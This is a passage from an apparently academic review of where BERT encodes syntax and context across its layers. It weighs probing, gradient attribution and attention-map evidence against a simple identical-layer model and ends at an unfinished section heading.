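The two kinds of evidence agree fairly well on syntax. The survey by Rogers and colleagues describes a wide consensus that syntactic information is most prominent in the middle layers. It reports that Hewitt and Manning were most successful at reconstructing grammatical trees from layers 6 to 9 of BERT-base and 14 to 19 of BERT-large. Goldberg found that BERT matched verbs with their subjects best around layers 8 and 9. Lin and colleagues reported that information about word order declines around layer 4, while information about hierarchical structure increases. The best heads for objects and determiners are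 in layers close to these.

The evidence for the other two stages is weaker. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?*, placed surface features in the lower layers, syntactic features in the middle and semantic features higher up. They also found the lower layers more useful for chunking, which divides a sentence into short phrases, and the middle layers for parsing. Rogers and colleagues call the conclusion about semantics surprising because performance peaked at the last layer on only one of the semantic tasks. On three others, it peaked around the middle and then fell considerably. Nelson Liu and colleagues, in another 2019 study that the survey covers, found that chunking, like part-of-speech tagging, worked best in the middle layers, however. The studies used different tasks, so it is hard to say which is right about chunking.

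Tenney and colleagues made the best-known argument that linguistic information appears in a particular order across BERT's layers. They compared eight tasks, from part-of-speech tagging to coreference, using two measures of where BERT encodes the relevant information.

The first measure lets a probe draw on all layers at once. For each task, the probe receives a weighted mixture of the hidden states at position $i$,

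$$m_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, z_i^{(\ell)}$$

where $z_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $\gamma$ is a scaling factor and the mixing weights $s_\ell$ add up to 1. The probe learns these weights during training. A large weight on layer 15 means that the probe found layer 15 useful. The average layer, $\sum_\ell \ell\, s_\ell$, summarises the weights in one number.

The second measure, cumulative scoring, estimates how many layers a correct answer requires. Tenney and colleagues trained one probe on layer 0 alone, another on layers 0 and 1, another on layers 0 to 2, and so on. The gain from layer $\ell$ is the difference between two successive scores, and the expected layer is the average layer weighted by those gains:

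$$\Delta_\ell = \text{Score}_\ell - \text{Score}_{\ell-1}, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

Suppose that a probe scores 60 with layer 0 alone, 80 once it can use layer 1, 85 once it can use layer 4 and 90 once it can use layer 10, with no other gains. The expected layer is

$$\frac{1 \times 20 + 4 \times 5 + 10 \times 5}{30} = 3$$

even though nothing improved at layer 3 and a sixth of the gain came only at layer 10. An expected layer of 3 therefore doesn't mean that layer 3 performs the task.

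By both measures, part-of-speech tags came first, followed by constituents (phrases), dependency relations, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. The order was the same in BERT-base and BERT-large. It resembles the order of steps in older language-processing software, which is why Tenney and colleagues called it a rediscovered "pipeline".

However, the two measures point to different layers. In the 24-layer BERT-large, the gains for many tasks were largest in layers 1 to 7, whereas the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues explain that a probe can guess many easy examples from shallow statistics in the early layers, while difficult ones need higher layers. Some semantic tasks, such as classifying relations between nouns and semantic proto-roles (properties such as whether a participant acts deliberately), had no clear location. Their mixing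 weights were close to uniform and their scores improved across nearly all layers, which fits poorly with a separate stage for semantics.

The order also holds only on average. In a sentence that begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on BERT-base first labelled "toronto" as a place. After they identified it as the thing that got "smoked", the label changed to an organisation, the sports team. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", they first labelled "today" as a date and a common noun. Those labels later changed to the ones for a television network's name, and the semantic role changed last. In both cases a supposedly early decision depended on a later one. The first example also shows that words can be close together and still be hard to interpret, because "toronto" stands right next to "smoked" and it still took several layers to settle what kind of thing "toronto"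 was.

According to Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, critics including Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) heavily contested the pipeline claim because it relies on probes. The main objection is that a good score may reflect the probe rather than BERT. This objection is strongest against absolute scores. Differences between layers are harder to dismiss, because a probe that learned the task without relying on BERT should do about equally well with any set of layers, and Tenney and colleagues compared probes of similar size.

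### Separating length from type

In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) repeated Tenney and colleagues' cumulative scoring on BERT-base with seven tasks. To separate the effect of distance from that of the task, they calculated the expected layer separately for examples with short, medium and long "context lengths". For a task about a single stretch of text, such as recognising a name, the context length is the length of that stretch. For a link between two stretches, it runs from the start of the first to the end of the second.

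For coreference, semantic roles, dependency relations and relations between nouns, the expected layer within each task rose clearly as longer examples were added. The type of link stays the same within a task, so this is better evidence for the distance claim than any comparison between tasks.

It also means that the apparent order of two tasks can depend on which examples a researcher uses. Suppose the expected layer is 3 for short names and 5 for long ones, and 2 for short dependency relations and 4 for long ones. Dependencies come first at either length. But if the test data contains only short names and long dependencies, names come first, with an expected layer of 3 against 4 for dependencies. Slobodkin and colleagues found this pattern in BERT. Dependency relations had a lower expected layer than names in every length range, but dependencies with a context length of at least 9 had a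 higher expected layer than names with a context length of 3 to 5.

To compare two tasks fairly, they gave both the same distribution of lengths. With $E(c, t)$ for the expected layer of task $t$ at context length $c$, and $P(c \mid t_1)$ for the share of examples of that length in the first task, the adjusted difference is

$$\sum_{c} \left[ E(c, t_2) - E(c, t_1) \right] P(c \mid t_1)$$

For one pair of tasks, this adjustment changed the difference by 1.24 layers, to more than 50 times its original size. For another pair, it removed 86% of the difference. When Slobodkin and colleagues allowed each task any mix of lengths, they got 196 different rankings of the seven tasks.

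Seven tasks have 5,040 possible rankings, and varying the length produced only about 4% of them, so the type of link still restricts the order considerably. Both length and type affect how many layers BERT needs, and the order in the original study reflects some combination of the two.

The rise with length doesn't show that deeper layers draw on more distant words, either. A long link may need more layers because the information travels in several short steps, each in a different layer, or because more words in between could be mistaken for the right one. A single layer that draws on distant words would give the same result, and the probe results fit all of these explanations.

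The more recent *Derivational Probing* examines the same problem by testing whether BERT builds small phrases before it connects them to the main verb. The method uses a structural probe, which learns a linear map of the hidden states so that the distance between two words' mapped vectors matches the number of grammatical links between the words. These links form a tree, in which "film" and "puts" are one link apart but seven positions apart in the text. The study rebuilt trees from successive sets of layers and calculated an expected layer for each part of the tree. It used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, including 5,000 for testing.

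The links between the main verb and its direct dependents had the highest expected layer in both BERT-base and BERT-large, for all four sentence patterns in the data. Phrases such as the subject or object came at earlier layers. The study calls this a bottom-up order, from small structures to large ones.

The larger structures also have longer links, and the study doesn't control for this. In one of its examples, "The film received positive reviews from critics," the links inside the phrases ("the" to "film", "positive" to "reviews", "from" to "critics") all span one position, while the main verb's links to "film", "reviews" and "from" span one, two and three. BERT may connect the main verb later because of its place in the tree, the distance, or both. On the same sentences, and so with the same link lengths, GPT-2 had similar expected layers for the small and large structures, which is some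 evidence against distance alone. But GPT-2 processes text only from left to right, so it isn't a clean control.

The study also tested whether the layer at which BERT connects the main verb affects subject-verb agreement when another noun comes between the two, as in "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes." BERT-base preferred the grammatical version in 984 of 1,000 cases and BERT-large in 983. In the failures, BERT-base tended to connect the main verb too early and BERT-large too late, from which the study infers that there is an optimal range of layers for this step. This is weak evidence, since there were only 16 and 17 failures and the two models made opposite errors.

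### The layer order in work from 2026

Some recent papers treat the order of layers as established. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (Liu and Wu, 2026) states in its literature review that shallower layers tend to capture local syntax and word forms, while middle and deeper layers integrate more complex semantic and discourse relations. *Towards Explainability*, also from 2026, is more exact and divides the layers into fixed bands. Its band for syntax, layers 6 to 9, matches the work on grammatical trees, but a sharp boundary before layer 10 is hard to reconcile with semantic tasks on which performance peaks in the middle layers or improves across all layers.

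Liu and Wu's own experiment gives a less tidy picture than their review. They studied four constructions, patterns of a whole clause that carry a meaning of their own:

- The resultative, as in "She painted the wall red".
- Caused motion, as in "He pushed the cart into the garage".
- The ditransitive, as in "She gave him a book".
- The "way" construction, as in "He fought his way to the top".

They ran 200 examples of each of the four constructions, taken from fiction, through BERT-base. The constructions' [CLS] vectors were most clearly separated at layer 4, after which the separation weakened slightly and levelled off. Simple probes were near the chance level of 25% at layer 1, but from layer 2 onwards they identified the construction with over 90% accuracy from the hidden state of the subject, the verb, the object or [CLS]. Recognising a clause-level pattern therefore does not seem to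 require the deeper half of the model.

However, a probe could do this task without any abstract idea of the construction, by relying on a few telltale words near the verb. Every example of the "way" construction contains the word "way", and the search pattern for ditransitives in one of the two text collections required a pronoun right after the verb. Liu and Wu compare their probes only with chance, not with a classifier that uses only such words. The result at layer 1 is also odd, because a verb like "gave" is a strong clue to the ditransitive even before any attention has taken place.

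In their September 2026 paper, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn tried to avoid probes by examining the lengths of hidden-state vectors, which most analyses ignore. For one token in a given layer, they measure how similar its vector's direction is to that of every token's vector in the text. They then fit a straight line that predicts each vector's length from this similarity. If the line fits well, they call the token a magnet. The magnet is repelling if vectors closer to its direction tend to be shorter, and attracting if they tend to be longer.

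They applied this to BERT and four decoder models, using 100 paragraphs of about 200 words each. In the early layers, the repelling magnets were mostly function words, such as "the" and "was". The correlation between a token's magnet score and whether it was a function or content word reached 0.8 and declined in deeper layers. In BERT's late layers, most magnets were attracting.

To test whether magnets matter, Liu and colleagues trained BERT further on a syntactic task, part-of-speech tagging, and a semantic one, judging whether a text is positive or negative. They then set the vectors of all strong magnets in one layer to zero. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random tokens.

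| Layer | Magnets removed | Tagging, random tokens removed | Tagging, magnets removed | Sentiment, random tokens removed | Sentiment, magnets removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repelling | 74.0% | 6.8% | 77.9% | 61.1% |
| 2 | repelling | 78.5% | 11.3% | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| 3 | repelling | 85.8% | 42.7% | 89.6% | 81.8% |
| 10 | attracting | 94.9% | 94.9% | 91.7% | 85.1% |
| 11 | attracting | 94.9% | 94.9% | 91.0% | 76.3% |
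| 12 | attracting | 92.9% | 90.2% | 90.4% | 69.6% |

Liu and colleagues take this as support for syntax in the early layers and semantics in the late ones. The early damage to tagging is large. At 6.8% accuracy, the model must be mistagging most content words as well as the function words whose vectors are gone.

The evidence from the late layers is less convincing. In layers 10 and 11, tagging accuracy is identical to four digits whether the procedure removes magnets or random tokens. This would happen if the tagging model had few or no strong attracting magnets there, leaving almost nothing to remove. The reported accuracy of the intact models, 91.5% for tagging and 94.9% for sentiment, is also puzzling because it implies that the tagger improves when it loses some of its vectors. The two figures may have been swapped, since 94.9% is exactly the tagging score in layers 10 and 11.

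Even the early result is only limited evidence about where BERT processes syntax. Whatever the procedure removes in layer 1 is missing from every layer above it, so the tagger could fail because a middle layer lacks the function words it needs. The experiment also tests part of speech, which is a property of single words, and doesn't compare near and distant words, so it can't show whether the length of a link affects the layer in which BERT resolves it.

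## Tracing each hidden state back to the input words

Attribution to the input words measures cumulative reach directly but, like probing, doesn't distinguish one long step from several short ones. Brunner and colleagues developed an attribution method called Hidden Token Attribution, and their results are the main evidence that BERT's cumulative reach grows with depth.

### From a gradient to a share

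The calculation starts with one hidden state, such as the one at "puts" after layer 6, and one input token, such as "film". The gradient of the hidden state with respect to the input vector of "film" is a table of 768 × 768 numbers. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the hidden state would change if one number in the input vector changed slightly. Hidden Token Attribution reduces this table to a single number, its norm, which is large when the entries are large. It then repeats this for every input token and divides each norm by the total. With $z_i^{(\ell)}$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ and $x_j$ for the input vector at position $j$, the share of token $j$ is

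$$c_{ij}^{(\ell)} = \frac{\left\lVert \partial z_i^{(\ell)} / \partial x_j \right\rVert}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left\lVert \partial z_i^{(\ell)} / \partial x_k \right\rVert}$$

Suppose the norms for the hidden state at "puts" are 3.0 for "puts" itself, 1.5 for "film", 1.0 for "praised" and 9.5 for all the other tokens together. The total is 15, so "puts" has a share of 20%, "film" 10% and "praised" just under 7%.

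A norm is never negative, so the shares have no sign. If a small change to "film" pushed the hidden state in exactly the opposite direction, "film" would still get 10%. Brunner and colleagues chose the norm to measure the size of each word's contribution. If they had wanted to know whether a word counts for or against a decision, they would have multiplied the gradient by the word's input vector, which gives a signed result.

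A gradient measures the effect of small changes to the input, so it can miss the effect of larger ones, such as replacing "film" with another word. For example, if an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, small changes barely shift its weights, but a different word might redirect them completely. A word with a low share may therefore still be important.

Finally, the shares are relative, so a word's share can fall because the hidden state has become less sensitive to that word or because it has become more sensitive to others. Shares also tend to be smaller in longer texts, since more tokens divide the same total.

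### How much of a word remains at its own position

Brunner and colleagues applied the method to BERT-base as it was after pre-training, without adapting it to a task. Their texts were 408 sentence pairs, 21,723 tokens in all, from the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), in which the question is whether two sentences mean the same thing. The inputs were between 26 and 92 tokens long. (Brunner and colleagues give an average of 58, but their totals work out at 53.)

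| After layer | Median share of a word in its own hidden state | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

After one layer, a word's median share in its own hidden state is already below a third. The share keeps falling in every later layer, but more and more slowly. In the first three layers, a word always has the largest share at its own position. After that, other tokens increasingly have the largest share, although the word itself still does at about 70% of positions in the last two layers. Its final median share of 10.7% is about six times what it would be if all the tokens had equal influence.

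The loss varies by type of word. From layer 4 onwards, most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs keep a larger share in their own hidden states than determiners, prepositions, conjunctions and pronouns. A plausible reason is that words like "the" and "of" mean little without the words around them.

Brunner and colleagues trained a mapping from hidden states back to input words. After the last layer, it still picked the right token 93% of the time when choosing among the tokens of the same input. The word is therefore recoverable even at many positions where another token has more influence, so the 10.7% share of influence is not the fraction of information about the word that remains.

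### Which distances matter at which depth

Brunner and colleagues next looked at where the rest of the influence comes from. They grouped the surrounding tokens by distance (one, two, three, four or five, six to ten, and eleven or more positions away) and plotted the average share of a token in each group by layer. The share for immediate neighbours peaked in the first layers, and the share for the most distant group peaked in the deepest ones.

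This plot is easy to misread because each group is scaled separately, so that its values over the 12 layers add up to one. For example, an immediate neighbour's share might fall from 10% in layer 1 to 5% in layer 12, while a distant word's share rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. If these were the only two layers, the scaled values in layer 12 would be 0.33 for the neighbour and 0.80 for the distant word. The distant word would have the taller bar even though the neighbour had more than 12 times as much influence. The plot shows the layer in which each group peaks, but it can't be used to compare two groups within a layer.

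A second plot does allow that comparison, for the first, middle and last layers. The closest neighbours contribute most in all three, while distant words contribute somewhat more in the later ones than in the first. Brunner and colleagues conclude that context remains mostly local throughout BERT. They also write that distant dependencies become relevant only in the last layers, but this claim is too strong because the increase is gradual.

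"Mostly local" is ambiguous because there are far more distant words than near ones. In an input of 58 tokens, a word in the middle has 10 others within five positions and 47 further away. If each of the 10 had a 3% share of the influence after layer 12 and each of the 47 had 1.26%, each near word would be more than twice as influential as each distant one, but the distant words would have 59% of the total influence and the near words 30%. These shares are invented, except for the 10.7% left for the word itself. Ranking individual words by influence therefore doesn't determine whether most of the influence is local.

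The texts may also favour long-range influence. Each MRPC input contains two sentences with similar wording, so many words appear in both. Brunner and colleagues traced several words in one randomly chosen pair about a "foodservice pie business" that doesn't fit a company's "long-term growth strategy". In the first layers, "fit" drew mostly on its neighbours. Near the last layers, it drew on "strategy" and on the "fit" in the second sentence. The word "long" drew on "term", skipping the hyphen between them, and on the same words in the other sentence.

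This is less of a concern because the analysis gave similar results on other data. The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) consists of single sentences averaging 11 tokens, so there is no paraphrase to match. The general trend was the same. Context was mostly local, and distant words had more influence in later layers, although such short sentences contain few words more than ten positions apart. Results were also very similar on 4,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

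Another experiment, which doesn't use gradients, also supports the claim that neighbours' role declines with depth. Brunner and colleagues trained maps to recover the token one, two or three positions away from a hidden state. The maps recovered these neighbours much less reliably than the token at the position itself, and they did worse with distance and with depth. Deep hidden states therefore contain less recoverable information about the words right next to them, though the experiment doesn't show what replaces that information.

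### The exception at [CLS]

[CLS] is the first token in the input, so its neighbours have no special relation to it. Its hidden state draws mainly on tokens around position 30, near the first [SEP], which separates the two sentences. The tokens immediately before and after that [SEP] contribute the most, and the second sentence seems to contribute more than the first.

Brunner and colleagues attribute this to next-sentence prediction, for which BERT uses [CLS]. The junction of two texts is a sensible place to look for signs that one continues the other. Running the same analysis on an encoder trained without next-sentence prediction would be a better test of their explanation.

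This is clear evidence of long-range influence in BERT, but it concerns one unusual position. It also qualifies the finding by Clark and colleagues that [CLS] attends very broadly in layer 12, because broad attention in the last layer doesn't mean that all the input words have equal influence. The influence is strongest at the border between two sentences, so it doesn't amount to combining a whole sentence.

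### What twelve identical layers would do

Cumulative reach can grow even if all the layers have the same narrow reach, and a simple network shows how closely the result can resemble BERT. At each position, every layer keeps 0.6 of the old hidden state and adds 0.2 of the state on either side:

$$z_i^{(\ell+1)} = 0.6\,z_i^{(\ell)} + 0.2\,z_{i-1}^{(\ell)} + 0.2\,z_{i+1}^{(\ell)}$$

No layer in this network ever reaches further than one position. After one layer, a word's share in its own hidden state is 0.60. After two layers it is

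$$0.6^2 + 2 \times 0.2^2 = 0.44$$

The first term is the part that stayed in place twice. The second is the part that moved one position to the left or right and came back. Continuing in this way, and ignoring the ends of the text, gives these shares:

| After layer | The word itself | Each word 1 away | Each word 2 away | Each word 3 away | Standard deviation of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
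| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 2.2 |

The last column gives the standard deviation, which measures how widely the influence spreads around the position. Its square, the variance, grows by $0.2 \times 1^2 + 0.2 \times 1^2 = 0.4$ in every layer, so the standard deviation after 12 layers is $\sqrt{12 \times 0.4}$, or about 2.2 positions.

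These identical layers reproduce the main trends in BERT. A word's share in its own hidden state falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The shares of immediate neighbours peak in layers 2 and 3, while more distant words gain influence later. Near words still have the largest shares in every layer.

The plot with separately scaled groups would be especially misleading here. A word eleven positions away can't influence the hidden state before layer 11. About 88% of the most distant group's scaled total would therefore fall in layer 12, even though its words supply less than a millionth of the hidden state. A reader might conclude that layer 12 specialises in long-range links when it does exactly the same thing as layer 1.

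This arithmetic is well established for other kinds of network. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) studied image networks whose layers each combine a small patch of neighbouring pixels. They used gradients to measure how strongly each input pixel affects a unit several layers up. When all the layers have the same weights, the influence across the input pixels approaches a bell curve whose width grows with the square root of the number of layers. In their experiments, the width grew as the number of layers to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.

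In *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) derived a related result for networks that operate on graphs, meaning items joined by links. Their measure is nearly the same as Hidden Token Attribution, but they add up the absolute values of the gradient's entries and divide by the total. If each layer averages over an item and its neighbours, and every path through the network is equally likely to be active, the expected influence matches a random walk with one step per layer. Residual connections approximately turn this into a "lazy" random walk, which is more likely to stay where it is. The 0.6 in the example represents this tendency to stay.

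By the square-root rule, once the spread has become roughly bell-shaped, doubling the number of identical layers divides a word's share in its own hidden state by about $\sqrt{2}$. Brunner and colleagues measured a share of 14.4% after layer 6, so the rule predicts 10.2% after layer 12, close to the 10.7% they measured. The match may be partly a coincidence, since their figures are medians and BERT isn't a linear network, but the decline doesn't require the upper six layers to mix words differently from the lower six.

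Some of the attribution results show that BERT's layers are not identical. If each layer moved information by only one position, 12 layers could not bring it from position 30 to [CLS], so at least one layer must move it further. After layer 1, [CLS] still has a share of over 40% in its own hidden state, while most types of word have less than 35% in theirs. The shares of [CLS] and [SEP] drop sharply in layer 4. The share of [SEP] rises again in layer 9, which can't happen in the identical-layer network. These differences concern special tokens and don't form a progression from near to far.

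BERT's locality comes from training rather than from its design. By contrast, the image networks studied by Luo and colleagues are local by design, and training widened the region that influenced a unit. Even so, BERT could have learned to be local in much the same way in every layer.

### Comparisons that would show a difference between layers

An informative test would be to plot the variance of distance against depth, using the same gradients. If the layers were identical, the plot would be a straight line until the ends of the text limited the distance. If deeper layers reach further, it should curve upwards. Researchers would have to exclude the special tokens, as they would for attention distance.

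A more direct test would measure each layer's reach separately, using gradients with respect to the hidden states just below it. *GlobEnc* (2022) does a calculation of this type. It multiplies the gradient by the hidden state below, entry by entry, then takes the norm and uses the result as an upper bound on how much each layer mixes information. The main obstacle is computing time. The calculation took about two hours for 256 short film reviews, whereas the other methods in the study took five seconds altogether. *Telling BERT's full story* applies both versions of the gradient, with respect to the input and to the layer below, to single attention heads.

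Pande and colleagues also measured gradients layer by layer, and found every layer most sensitive to nearby tokens. They took gradients of the attention output before the residual connection adds back the unchanged copy of each word, so that copy can't account for the result. They report negligible sensitivity to words that were neither nearby nor grammatically related. But they sorted tokens into three groups, which are too broad to show whether the typical distance changes from layer to layer.

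Another approach is to make the layers more alike and measure the effect on accuracy. Pande and colleagues trained versions of BERT-base in which every head could attend to at most six positions on either side, then made some or all layers share attention parameters. The table gives accuracy on MNLI and three other tasks: recognising duplicate questions (QQP), judging sentiment (SST-2) and deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI).

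| Model | QQP | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BERT-base | 90.9 | 91.8 | 83.7 | 90.8 |
| Six positions, no sharing | 90.46 | 90.65 | 81.15 | 89.0 |
| Six positions, layers 1–10 share | 90.4 | 91.16 | 80.7 | 88.45 |
| Six positions, layers 1–11 share | 88.8 | 91.3 | 74.3 | 83.2 |
| Six positions, all 12 share | 86.5 | 87.8 | 67.6 | 72.1 |

Once attention is local, sharing its parameters across the first ten layers barely lowers accuracy. Sharing them with layer 11 as well lowers accuracy on MNLI by more than six points, and adding layer 12 lowers it by almost seven more. Pande and colleagues explain that the last layer has to produce the model's output. The top layers therefore do need something different, but it can't be longer reach, because the six-position limit applies to them too.

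*ALBERT* (2019) introduced an encoder that reuses one set of parameters in all its layers. The study also tested sharing only the attention parameters, without limiting attention distance. In a model with input vectors of the usual size, this lowered the average score from 82.3 to 81.6, while sharing all parameters lowered it to 79.8.

These results show that layers don't need different attention parameters to perform well, but they don't show that the layers behave alike. Each layer receives different hidden states, so the same parameters can produce different attention. *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (2020) followed one ALBERT head through training and found that its diagonal pattern, with attention on nearby tokens, emerged in layer 8 before layer 2 and in layer 1 last. Still, ALBERT's layers do seem more alike than BERT's. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*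 (2022) found that the linguistic concepts in ALBERT's hidden states varied relatively little between layers, and attributed this to the shared parameters.

ALBERT would therefore be a useful trained counterpart to the 0.6 and 0.2 network. If Hidden Token Attribution gave similar curves for ALBERT and BERT on the same texts, BERT's curves couldn't count as evidence that each layer had learned its own role.

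### Attribution by distance in later studies

In *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020), Hao, Dong and colleagues came closer to measuring the reach of single layers. They fine-tuned BERT-base on several tasks and calculated how much each attention link contributed to the model's final answer. One layer at a time, they increased all the attention weights from zero to their actual values in 20 steps, calculating at each step how sensitive the answer was to each weight. A link's score is its average sensitivity multiplied by its actual weight. In one of their examples, links to [SEP] have large attention weights but small scores, so the method may avoid much of the distortion that [SEP] causes in ordinary attention distances.

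Hao and colleagues then built a tree from the strongest links and plotted the distances its links spanned in each layer. On SST-2, where the input is a single text, the distances increased steadily from layer to layer. On MNLI, where the input is two sentences, the links were fairly short in the first two layers and again in layers 6 to 8, and became longer in the top three. They suggest that BERT first processes each sentence locally and then compares the two.

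The SST-2 result is among the best evidence that individual layers reach further as depth increases. It compares individual links rather than accumulated influence, so identical layers can't easily explain it. But the way the tree is built complicates the comparison. The tree adds each word only once, working down from the top layer, so a link that recurs in several layers counts only in the highest one. In layer 12, the tree connects every word it contains to [CLS], the token at the start of the text that the classifier uses, so the length of these links depends only on each word's position. The models had also been trained for these tasks, so the pattern may not hold for BERT after pre-training alone. On MNLI, the links become short again in the middle layers, which doesn't fit a steady progression.

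Studies from 2025 and 2026 leave part of this question open. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) replaced single tokens with the substitutes that disturbed the model least and tracked the effect through BERT's layers on 500 inputs. The disturbance generally grew with depth, except in the last layer. The paper measured the size of this change but did not separate nearby positions from distant ones.

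*ADAG* (2026) does relate attribution to distance, but in Llama 3.1 8B, a decoder. It traced what influenced individual feed-forward neurons and what those neurons influenced. In later layers, most of the attribution to the input went to the marker at the start of the text, which the study had to exclude. It also found that the neurons that most affected an output token tended to be further from that token in the early layers than in the late ones. This is the same accumulation over layers, measured toward the output instead of back to the input, because an early neuron has more layers above it to carry its effect to other positions.

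## Why attention maps and input attributions disagree in deeper layers

An attention map describes a single layer, while an attribution to the input words covers every layer up to that one. In *Telling BERT's full story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer measured how much the two differ. They applied Hidden Token Attribution, the gradient method that gives each token a share of the influence on a hidden state, to the output of each attention head. For each head, they calculated one set of shares for the hidden states entering it and another for the original input words.

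Pascual and colleagues ran BERT-base, without fine-tuning, on 1,800 sentence pairs from MNLI. The inputs were 6 to 64 tokens long, with a median of 34. They call a pattern "local" when it concerns the hidden states just below a head and "global" when it concerns the input words. Neither term refers to the distance between words, so a head that connects the first and last words of a text is still "local" if one looks only at its own layer.

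### Agreement within a layer

Attention weights agreed closely with the shares of the hidden states just below. The Pearson correlation was above 0.85 for 90% of the heads and above 0.7 for all but two. Pascual and colleagues take this as evidence that the gradient method correctly tracks the flow of information.

Much of the agreement follows from the formula, though. With $W_V$ for the learned matrix that turns the hidden state $z_j$ into a value vector, the gradient of a head's output $u_i$ has two parts:

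$$\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial z_j} = \alpha_{ij} W_V + \text{the effect of } z_j \text{ on the attention weights}$$

The matrix $W_V$ is the same for every token, so the size of the first part is the attention weight times a constant, and that part alone would reproduce the attention weights exactly. The high correlation therefore confirms that the calculation works, but it isn't an independent check on attention. The first part also ignores the size of the value vector. If a head gives 0.9 of its weight to a token whose value vector is zero, that token adds nothing to the output. It still gets most of the attribution, because a small change in its hidden state would change its value vector.

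### Disagreement with the input words

The correlation between attention weights and the input words' attribution shares fell quickly with depth. After four layers, it was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median was below 0.25. Rank correlation, which compares only how the tokens are ranked, declined similarly.

Pascual and colleagues attribute the disagreement to mixing. The hidden states already contain information from other words, and a head passes all of it on. Brunner and colleagues found that after layer 6, a word's median share in its own hidden state is only 14.4%. If a head in layer 7 gave all its weight to one position, about a seventh of its output would typically come from the word there.

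However, a small input share for the attended word wouldn't by itself lower the correlation. Take the five words "the critics praised the film" and a head that, at one position, gives all its weight to "film". Suppose 30% of the hidden state at that position comes from "film" and 17.5% from each of the other four words. The correlation between attention weights and input shares is then 1, because the other four words have equal shares, all smaller than that of "film". Now suppose "film" still has 30%, but "praised" has 55% and the other three words have 5% each. The correlation drops to 0.25.

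The low correlations therefore suggest that deep hidden states draw unevenly on particular other words, but they don't show how far away those words are. In the example, the correlation would still be 0.25 if the 55% belonged to the first word of the sentence instead of "praised".

Attention to [SEP] may account for a good part of the decline. When a head gives most of its weight to [SEP], its attention matches the input shares only if the [SEP] token still dominates its own hidden state. The token's share of that state drops sharply in layer 4, and attention to [SEP] becomes high in layer 5. Pascual and colleagues don't report the correlations without special tokens, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the mismatch concerns ordinary words.

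### Direction and distance

Pascual and colleagues also averaged each head's attention by relative position, such as one token back or five tokens ahead, and corrected for long distances occurring less often. In the first layers, heads attended mostly to preceding tokens, and three heads in layer 2 gave almost no weight to following ones. In the later layers, most heads attended mainly to following tokens.

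German and Arabic versions of BERT followed the same trend on XNLI, a multilingual counterpart to MNLI. Arabic is written from right to left, but Pascual and colleagues reversed the token order so that the input ran from left to right. The researchers suggest that BERT, like people, processes language from left to right, even though its training uses the words on both sides of a masked word.

This result concerns only the direction of attention. Pascual and colleagues summarised each layer by its centre of mass, the average relative position of the attended tokens, with earlier positions counted as negative. A head that splits its weight evenly between the two adjacent tokens has a centre of 0, as does one that splits it evenly between the tokens 30 positions away on either side. If a head switches from the previous token to the next one, its centre moves from −1 to +1 while its attention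 distance stays at 1.

Special tokens could also produce part of the shift from earlier to later tokens. Clark and colleagues found that heads in early layers attend to [CLS], those in middle layers to [SEP], and those in deep layers to periods and commas. Suppose the token at position 17 of a 34-token input gives half its attention to a special token and the rest is centred on itself. The centre of its attention moves back by 8 positions if the special token is [CLS], at the start, and forward by 8.5 if it is the final [SEP]. The strictly local heads Clark and colleagues identified don't show this shift, since those that attend to the next token tend to be in lower layers than those that attend to the previous one.

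When Pascual and colleagues traced the same heads back to the input words, the balance between earlier and later words was much more even, especially after layer 4. They explain that the two directions offset each other. Suppose that after the early layers, each hidden state comes half from its own word and half from the word two positions back. A deeper head that attends only to the next token then draws equally on the next word and the previous one, so its attention is centred at +1 but its input attribution is centred at 0.

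A flatter spread of attribution over the input words would fit growing cumulative reach, but a stack of identical layers produces one too. Pascual and colleagues scale each head's plot to its own highest value and report centres of mass rather than average distances, so their results don't show how much the reach grows.

Pascual and colleagues' analysis of block maps, in which tokens attend within their own sentence, is more informative about the use of nearby and distant context. Most of the other attention patterns that Kovaleva and colleagues described are no longer recognizable when traced back to the input, although nearby tokens still tend to contribute most. The blocks remain visible in the early layers, so the hidden states there must have drawn mainly on their own sentence. Pascual and colleagues found no blocks in the attributions beyond layer 4 and conclude that later layers combine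 context more globally.

This is evidence that cumulative reach grows from one sentence to the pair, but it doesn't show that layer 5 works differently from the layers before it. If every layer took 5% of each hidden state from the other sentence, about 14% of the state would come from the other sentence after three layers and 34% after eleven. The blocks would become hard to see at some depth even though all the layers behaved alike.

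The blocks also fit poorly with the first stage of the three-stage account, because a token within a block can draw on its whole sentence, not just on its neighbours. The account describes a change from neighbouring words to one sentence, but the change in MNLI is from one sentence to two.

### When different attention weights give the same output

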